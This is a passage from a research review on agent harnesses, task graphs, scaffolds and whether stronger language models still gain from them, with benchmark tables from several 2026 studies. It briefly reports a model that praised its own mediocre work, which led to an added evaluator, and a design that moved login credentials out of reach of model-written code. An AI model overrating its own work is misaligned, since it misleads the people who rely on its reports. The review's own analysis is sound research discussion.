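Software can easily do the first two checks, but they show only that a graph is well formed. In Procedural Graphs, for instance, the program verifies that arrows connect existing steps and that every step leads to an end point, but not that the tool named in a step exists. For that, it relies on an instruction in the refiner's prompt to use available tools.

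Garg and colleagues expect experts to find errors more easily in a drawn graph than in text. Reviewers may find faults in most model-written graphs, as they did in JourneyBench. But expert approval isn't enough. A person designed the MultiChallenge graph, yet it lowered success by 29 points, which became clear only when the agent was run with it.

### Upkeep when rules change

GraphMind updates its graph continuously. When an investigation goes well, the program increases the weight of the steps and links used in it, which makes the agent more likely to see them again. At regular intervals, it multiplies every weight by (1 − ρ), so that steps and links no longer in use lose influence. If ρ were 10%, an unused link would lose half its weight in about seven intervals. Zhu and colleagues report that this reinforcement reduced the rate of hallucinations by 26%.

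Gradual fading suits a computer system that changes bit by bit, but not a new policy. If the shop lowers its approval threshold from 500 to 300 dollars, the change applies at once, but the link that sends a 400-dollar refund straight to payment would still have a high weight from all the times it was correct. Fading would also weaken a correct link for a rare case, such as suspected fraud, because the agent seldom uses it.

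Testing edits on held-out cases can also keep an outdated rule in place. If the shop's test cases still count a $400 payment without approval as correct, the program will reject an edit that applies the new threshold. The shop would have to update the test cases before updating the graph.

Leung and colleagues suggest treating failures during runs as signs that a graph needs maintenance. But a payment under the old threshold would go through without an error message, so there would be no failure to detect. The shop could instead record which passage of the policy each step came from. Anyone who changes a passage could then find and review the affected steps. The experiments on PADME and Procedural Graphs used fixed rules, so they don't show how much work such changes would take.

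### Costs the studies leave out

Lu and colleagues report that on ALFWorld, the agent took fewer steps with a graph but used 55% more tokens because of the extra calls to the guidance model. They don't report the total computation needed to build the graphs. The published settings imply about 400 simulated runs for the ten rounds on EnterpriseArena, with 200 for training and 200 for testing the edits. On HotpotQA, ten rounds with 1,000 held-out questions would require up to 12,000 runs.

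These runs also need an environment where mistakes do no harm and a program can score the result. EnterpriseArena provides one, but the shop would have to build its own by copying its order and payment systems and writing test cases with known answers.

Other studies leave out some of the human work involved. Garg and colleagues don't report how long experts would need to review a graph, or how long engineers would need to attach functions to its steps. Wu and colleagues can train their graph network in about three minutes, but that excludes the time needed to build the tool graph by hand. Zhu and colleagues describe GraphMind as needing no human authoring, but it needs a large collection of incident reports, which engineers wrote while they solved the problems themselves.

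Results can also leave out failed attempts. *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026) used a model to grade 1,044 generated workflows, all with a valid structure. It excluded invalid workflows because users would presumably discard them and try again. The quality scores therefore don't count those retries, which matter most for a weak model that needs several attempts to produce one valid workflow.

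## Whether stronger models still benefit

Many of the gains from external structures were measured on weak models. Luo and colleagues chose inexpensive models to test STAGE, and one of ProcLLM's main results was that a task network let a small model beat a larger one. One objection is that these gains will go out of date as models improve. Developers usually add a fixed order, a subtask or a check because some model failed without it. The next model may no longer fail there, but the structure stays, where it at best wastes time and tokens and at worst holds the new model to a method that suited the old one. On this view, a developer who waits for the next model gets the improvement without having to build and maintain a graph.

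The objection is strongest against structures that make up for a weakness in the model. The shop's eligibility template includes instructions for counting the days since delivery, which a better model may not need. But the shop requires a manager to approve the 620-dollar refund because it wants a person to take responsibility for large payments, however capable the model is. Enforcing this rule would still become less valuable if better models reliably asked for approval without enforcement.

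### What developers removed and kept

Claude Code's to-do list fits the objection well. When Anthropic launched the agent, the model needed the list to stay on track and still often strayed from its goal, so the harness reminded it every five turns. Anthropic explains that the list limited later models because the reminders led them to stick to it when they should have revised it. Claude Code no longer gives its newest models a to-do tool by default. Yet reminders at the same interval raised success for all four of the older models that Liu and colleagues tested, so a tool that helps older models may limit newer ones.

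Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported after a talk with the same team in July 2026 that it had recently cut Claude Code's standing prompt by 80%. He added that the team no longer recommends putting examples in the prompt for recent models, and that lists of prohibitions can make those models' work worse.

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of simplifying a harness that builds whole applications. The engineer starts from the principle that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone:

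| Part of the harness | The problem it addressed | What the engineer did with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the history and starting a fresh session | Sonnet 4.5 finished early when it believed it was near its context limit | Dropped it with Opus 4.5, which largely stopped doing this |
| Sprints that each build one feature | Models lost coherence on long builds | Dropped them with Opus 4.6 |
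| A planner that expands a short request into a full specification | The model built too little without one | Kept it |
| An evaluator that tries out the application | The model praised its own mediocre work | Kept it, but ran it at the end instead of after every sprint |

With Opus 4.5, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but its game worked, while the single agent's didn't respond to the player. Opus 4.6 worked coherently on a music program for over two hours without sprints, but the evaluator still found gaps, such as a record button that captured no sound. The engineer concludes that the evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks the model can't do reliably alone, and that better models change which harnesses are useful without narrowing the range.

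These are one engineer's judgments of a few applications, and such judgments are hard to make. The engineer first tried to simplify by cutting many parts at once, but the results got worse and the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to keep asking what they can stop doing. Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter its tool results instead of receiving them in full. But some parts of a harness become more useful with a better model. On the same test, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much room it had to summarise its history, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84% with the same setup.

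The advice also recommends some enforced boundaries, such as a dedicated tool for actions that are hard to reverse, so that the harness can ask the user to confirm them and log them properly. A stronger model can be a reason for a stricter boundary. Anthropic describes an earlier design in which code written by Claude ran in the same container as login credentials. Limiting what those credentials allowed would have relied on Claude being unable to do much harm with them, an assumption that becomes riskier as Claude improves. The developers instead moved the credentials out of the code's reach.

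### Fixed workflows in a navigation test

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, tested the objection with models that follow written directions through simulated buildings. In the plain agent loop, the model can request a camera image, go forward, left or right, or stop. It decides for itself when to look, check its position or turn back.

They compared this loop with two existing workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, which fix when the program calls the model and how it uses the answers. Both workflows also use waypoints, nearby places that a program suggests as the next destination. In a further version of the loop, the model still directed the run but could move only by choosing a waypoint from the same predictor that SmartWay uses. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal:

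| Model | Loop, basic moves | Loop, waypoints only | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40 | – | 38 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 67 | 49 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 | 57 | 73 | 45 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 | – | 52 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 | – | 59 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 84 | 65 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 81 | 62 | 62 |

The two workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, did slightly better than the basic loop with GPT-5.5 but much worse with Opus 5.5. Switching from GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.5 raised success by 36 points in the basic loop, but by only 16 points in SmartWay and 15 in O2C-Nav.

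Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger models make better use of a loop they direct themselves. The waypoints column suggests that this may be true of weaker models too. GPT-5.5 reached 67% when it used SmartWay's waypoints but chose for itself when to look and move, 18 points more than in the SmartWay workflow. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each gained 19 points from the same change. SmartWay's fixed procedure may therefore have lowered all three models' scores by about the same amount, and GPT-5.5 came out slightly ahead only because it gained so much from the waypoints. The comparison is rough because the systems also differ in other ways, including how they handle the history.

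Each score comes from the same 100 episodes, and most workflow scores come from a single run. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the small gains for GPT-5.5 could be chance. A simple loop called mini-SWE-agent raised GPT-5.5's score to 52% without any workflow, and another team measured only 44% for GPT-5.5 in SmartWay. The losses of 13 to 21 points with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are much less likely to be chance.

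Zhou and colleagues also tested whether it is better to impose waypoints or merely offer them. In the last column, the model could also use a map that the program built during the run:

| Model | Basic moves only | Waypoints only | Choice of both | Choice of both, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 5 | 43 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49 | 59 | 51 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68 | 69 | 77 | 78 |
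| Claude Opus 5 | 71 | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 86 |

Requiring the waypoints greatly improved the performance of Haiku, the smallest model, but barely changed that of the strongest models, which did better when they could choose whether to use them. Haiku did best without that choice, perhaps because a weaker model is worse at judging when to use an aid. Given the choice, Opus 5.5 needed about 40% fewer calls than with basic moves alone. Some differences between neighbouring columns are too small to rely on, especially where the researchers ran a setting only once.

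Navigation also differs from the shop's refunds in that any route to the goal counts as a success, so the test can't show whether a workflow makes an agent carry out required steps.

A second 2026 study, *RIFT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues), suggests that the general-purpose harness around a strong model matters less than the model. Coding agents had to rebuild a room in a simulator from one photograph. On 30 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.7 out of 100 in Codex, 43.8 in Claude Code and 42.5 in a bare loop with only a command line. Opus 5.5 scored 56.1 in Claude Code. The weaker GLM 5.3 Flash did best in the bare loop and worst in Claude Code, so an elaborate harness doesn't necessarily help weak models either.

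### Larger gains for a strong model on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reached a result that seems to contradict the objection. The study was preregistered, which means that Starace published the hypotheses and the plan of analysis before collecting data. It covered 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) from GAIA, with three attempts at each, and compared three harnesses:

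- ReAct is the plain agent loop.
- Planner-Actor-Rater has a planner divide the task, an actor carry out the subtasks with tools, and a rater either accept the work or ask for revisions.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a plan without using tools. A fresh prompt then gives the same model the plan to carry out.

Starace predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for more capable models. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness, leaving out runs affected by a software fault:

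| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the prediction held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. On Level 2, Opus had the largest gap between the two methods, answering 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater.

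A gap doesn't always mean that structure helped, though. On Level 1, Haiku got 23% right with planner-then-executor, about half its best score. Starace had predicted that planning ahead would help most on questions with attached documents. The data supported this in one of ten comparisons, and in none after Starace excluded the faulty runs. However, only 16 questions had such attachments.

After a tool error on Level 2, agents still reached the right answer in 57% of runs with Planner-Actor-Rater, 51% with planner-then-executor and 38% with ReAct. A rater may catch errors that a plain loop misses, and a written plan may remain usable after a step fails, but the study didn't test either explanation.

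The most serious confound is that the harnesses had different tools: ReAct had an interactive browser, while the two structured harnesses had a web search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus is between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater, so the tools could account for some or all of it. The fairest test of structure compares the two harnesses with identical tools. In Starace's statistical model, Opus gained almost the same amount from both, so this comparison shows no clear benefit from adding a rater. The study did not include a plain loop with the same tools.

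Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, despite originally planning to leave it on. A model that can't reason before it acts has more to gain from a harness that makes it write a plan. The gap might be smaller with reasoning on, which is how people normally use these models.

348 of the 6,255 planned runs never finished. Many failed because Anthropic's service returned a code that the software couldn't read. This problem mostly affected the Claude models in the structured harnesses. Opus finished only 82% of its Level 2 runs with Planner-Actor-Rater. If the failed runs count as wrong answers, Opus's gap falls from 28 points to 14. A 14-point gap still contradicts a simple rule that structure matters less for stronger models, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

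### How both results can hold

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. GPT-5.5 is the only model tested in both, and apart from the waypoints, the harness made little difference to it in either. Opus 4.7, which gained most on GAIA, is older than Opus 5.5, which had the second-largest loss from O2C-Nav, after Fable 5.1.

Whether a model benefits from structure also depends on the task. Opus 4.7 hardly needed help with Level 1 of GAIA but got almost half of Level 2 wrong in the plain loop. The Anthropic engineer found the same pattern with the evaluator, which helped only with tasks near the limit of what the model could do. As models improve, structure may stop helping with today's tasks but become useful for harder ones.

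But a lack of room for improvement explains only why a structure stops helping, not why the navigation workflows made strong models much worse. A likelier reason is that those workflows removed choices from the model. Planner-Actor-Rater adds a plan and a review but still lets the actor choose its tools and react to what it finds. SmartWay controls when the model looks and what happens with the answer. The optional waypoints and map added information without removing choices, and they helped even Opus 5.5.

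This explanation also fits Devstral-small, whose trained habit of reproducing a bug before patching it was better than the plan it received. A program that enforced the plan would have kept the model from working in that better order. For the shop, the explanation suggests relaxing the instructions inside each step as models improve, while still enforcing the few transitions that must not vary. Neither study tests this directly. A proper test would give several generations of models the same tools and tasks, and compare added information with fixed routing.

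### Whether training can replace the structure

If stronger models need less structure, they may have learned it in training. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) studied when this is possible in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They put a model inside a harness, recorded the runs, and trained a second model to produce the whole record by itself. If the second model does as well alone as the first did in the harness, the harness is no longer necessary.

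Their theoretical argument concerns reachability, the question of whether the arrows in a graph lead from one point to another. The shop faces this question when it traces the effects of a mistake. In its eight-step refund graph, for example, it may want to know whether a wrong order lookup (step 2) affects the letter to the customer (step 8). In the harness, the model only answers whether one particular arrow exists, and a program does the rest:

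1. It puts step 2 on a list of reached steps.
2. It takes the next unchecked step on the list, asks the model about an arrow from there to every other step, and adds any new steps it finds. Step 2 leads to steps 3 and 4, step 3 leads to 5 and 6, step 4 adds nothing new, step 5 leads to 7, and step 6 leads to 8.
3. It stops when it reaches the target or has no unchecked steps left.

This is a breadth-first search. For a graph with *N* points, it needs at most *N*² table lookups (here 64) and memory proportional to *N*.

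Without the program, the student has to answer from the whole graph. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, but the path it must trace can grow with the graph. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, anything a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size that can include majority gates.

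Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe they can't, but nobody has proved this. If they can't (NL ⊈ TC⁰), no student of this kind can answer every reachability question, even though the harness can.

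A little reasoning doesn't change the result. If the student may write *c* log₂ *n* symbols for an input of length *n*, there are few enough possible texts that a circuit can check them all at once. With *c* = 1 and an input of a million symbols, the student may write about 20 symbols of reasoning.

Current reasoning models write far more than this, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Given enough space, a model can write out the search itself. The theorem also concerns graphs of every size, so a model that it covers could still handle every graph a company is likely to draw. An agent loop is also a harness in this sense, because it calls the model repeatedly and keeps a history. The theorem therefore supports repeated calls with stored results, but it gives no reason to prefer a graph written by developers over a loop that the model directs.

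### When students caught up with the harness

Gai and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with tiny models that they trained from scratch. The tasks included writing correctly nested brackets and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box to a target. The harness searched for solutions and backtracked from mistakes. A student of the same size as the model in the harness never caught up, whatever the amount, mixture or format of the training records. Several other changes did close the gap:

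| What changed | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A larger student | Brackets and Sokoban | It matched the harness and eventually did better |
| A simpler harness that deletes a fixed number of symbols after an error | Brackets | A student of the same size matched it on familiar inputs, but not fully on unfamiliar ones |
| Longer written reasoning | Arithmetic with 20 operations | The model matched the harness once it wrote out 19 or 20 of the steps |
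| A student with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion | Competition maths | It did better than the harness |

In the maths experiment, the harness had Qwen3-1.7B write many solutions and merge them in stages. It solved 43.6% of the problems, using 85 calls on each. The model alone solved about 31%, and a student of the same size solved about 36% in one attempt. Training more of the student's parameters made little difference, so the gap depended on the student's size.

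The success of the 4B student is weaker evidence that a model can learn a harness's strategy, because a larger model is usually better at maths to begin with and could beat the harness without learning it. The result still matters to someone choosing between a small model with a harness and a larger model without one, since the larger model was more accurate and needed only one call.

A model with unusual skill for its size also gained less from the harness. Gai and colleagues tested QED-Nano, a 4B model trained to write proofs, on 300 problems from its own training collection. No version of the harness with up to seven calls clearly improved its results. A larger version did, but its records would have been more than five times the length a student model could learn in one piece.

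### Planning habits tied to one harness

Training can also give a model habits that work best in one harness. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran open models in four harnesses for programming. Developers had trained two of these models on records from OpenHands, a widely used open-source harness. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that they and their base models solved:

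| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, base model | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius's version, trained on OpenHands | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, base model | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego's version, trained on OpenHands | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |

Nebius's model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of this kind of loss to planning habits, such as how finely a model divides its work and when it stops exploring. But some of the drop has simpler causes. The Qwen3-32B base model, which had no such training, also fell from 29% to 8%. SWE-Lego's score collapsed in OpenCode because its tool calls were in a format OpenCode couldn't read.

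In one experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B running in Claude Code solved 42.8% of issues with no plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with a plan from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing, so its plan probably also contained information about the bug. This may be why self-written plans helped more here than in Oota and colleagues' study.

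Thangarajah and colleagues then tried to train the model to plan. They collected 576 successful runs in which another model, GLM-4.7, wrote a plan in Claude Code and carried it out. After training on these runs, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 52.8% of issues without a plan and 55.8% when it wrote one first. The second figure is close to the result with Sonnet's plans.

The benefit carried over only partly to other harnesses. When the model wrote its own plan both before and after training, training raised its success by 7.6 points in Claude Code, 5.2 in mini-SWE-agent and 2.0 in OpenCode, though the OpenCode gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. Both of the study's training sets contained planning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of training on a stronger model's successful runs, with or without plans.

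Behavior learned in training is also harder to change than an external structure, because the shop can't edit a model's weights the way it can edit a line in a graph.

### Searches that models run for themselves

Some planning abilities may not improve with model size at all. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about formal planning problems. They fitted a statistical model in which a correct answer requires two separate abilities:

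P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Each θ is the language model's level of one ability, each *b* is how much of that ability the question demands, and σ turns the difference into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, a strong ability can't make up for a weak one. If a model has a 90% chance on one part and a 10% chance on the other, it answers correctly 9% of the time. Perfecting the stronger ability would raise that only to 10%.

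A statistical model with two planning abilities fitted the answers better than one with a single ability. The first ability, operational reasoning, is judging whether an action is allowed and what it changes. It improved with language-model size and with longer reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, is working out everything that can be reached and what every successful plan must pass through, and it hardly changed.

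An external record of the search didn't help much. In one condition, the models worked in OpenCode and used four files to record the states still to explore, the states already visited, the dead ends and the possible answers. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no better than with ordinary reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B still got almost none of the hardest search questions right.

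Huang and colleagues then tested which part of the search went wrong. They had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to do the search, or gave it the correct and complete result of one. These are the percentages of correct answers on the three types of question that depend most on enumeration:

| Type of question | Ordinary reasoning | Model writes the search program | Correct search result supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
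| Which conditions can be reached | 57 | 35 | 70 |
| Which conditions every successful plan must pass through | 54 | 22 | 52 |
| Which actions can ever become possible | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Providing the correct result clearly helped with only one type of question. On that type, providing a false result lowered success by 23 points compared with providing no result. The researchers tested no leading commercial models, so the weakness may not extend to them.

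The files failed because they left the search to the model, which had to choose the next state to explore, record the result and determine when the search was finished. The program in Gai and colleagues' reachability argument would succeed there because code does all of this and the model answers only simple questions.

Code is only a partial remedy, though, if the model has to describe the problem in it. Qwen's programs produced a correct search result for 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the model answered every one of those correctly. Most failures came from mistakes in the programs, which often described the problem wrongly and then searched the wrong set of states.
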